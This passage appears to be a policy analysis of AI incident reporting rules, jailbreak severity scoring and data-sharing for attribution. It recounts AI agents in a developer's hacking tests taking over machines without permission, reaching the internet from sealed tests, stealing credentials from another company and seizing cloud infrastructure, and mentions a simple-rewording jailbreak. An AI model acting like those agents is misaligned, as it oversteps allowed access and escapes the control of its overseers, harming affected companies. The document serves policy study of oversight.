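A duty to report incidents would have changed little in June, because both Anthropic and the government had already received the warning. A shared way to judge the warning's severity might have helped more. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets the user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could learn the technique.

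By those criteria, Amazon's finding would score very low on capability gain, if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score fairly high on ease of discovery, since the rewording was simple. A scheme that added up the scores could therefore rate a harmless trick as moderately serious. It would be better to set a threshold for capability gain and ignore the other scores unless a jailbreak meets it. Governments should also be wary of letting developers alone write the scale used to determine when governments intervene.

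A reporting duty could have made a large difference in July, depending on its deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on 5 July within 24 hours, it would have told the authorities by 6 July, the day before hacking tests resumed. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, as agents were reaching the internet again. Under a 15-day deadline, the usual limit in California's SB 53, the report could have arrived on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

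SB 53 may not have covered the events of 5 July, because its test is whether an incident reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's staff had not yet recognised how serious the agents' behaviour was. A rule would work better if it depended on plain facts, such as an agent taking over a system without permission or reaching the internet from a sealed test. OpenAI did tell the maker of the compromised software about the flaw on 6 July. Ordinary reports of that kind help get a flaw repaired, but they needn't reveal that an AI agent found and used it.

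A reporting rule based on plain facts would produce many reports. Even UK AISI's tests led to unauthorised actions online, and a large developer runs far more tests. Somebody would have to pick out the few reports that matter. The US agency that defends critical infrastructure would be a natural choice, but it has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

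Sharing records could have sped up attribution by several days. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer. If Hugging Face had sent the server name, the storage account and the stolen credentials to a trusted clearing house on 16 July, and developers had been obliged to search their own records for them, OpenAI could have found the match within a day or so. The companies could have compared digital fingerprints instead of exchanging full logs, which contain passwords, attack code and customers' data. Digital fingerprints are short codes computed from each item, and comparing them reveals a match without exposing most of the underlying information.

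Finding the match on 17 July would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have prevented further trouble at OpenAI. The company stopped the tests only after the alert of 19 July. That same day, agents in its research systems had used a publicly known flaw to take control of one of its machines and spread to others, and agents from a different unreleased model had taken control of part of its cloud infrastructure.
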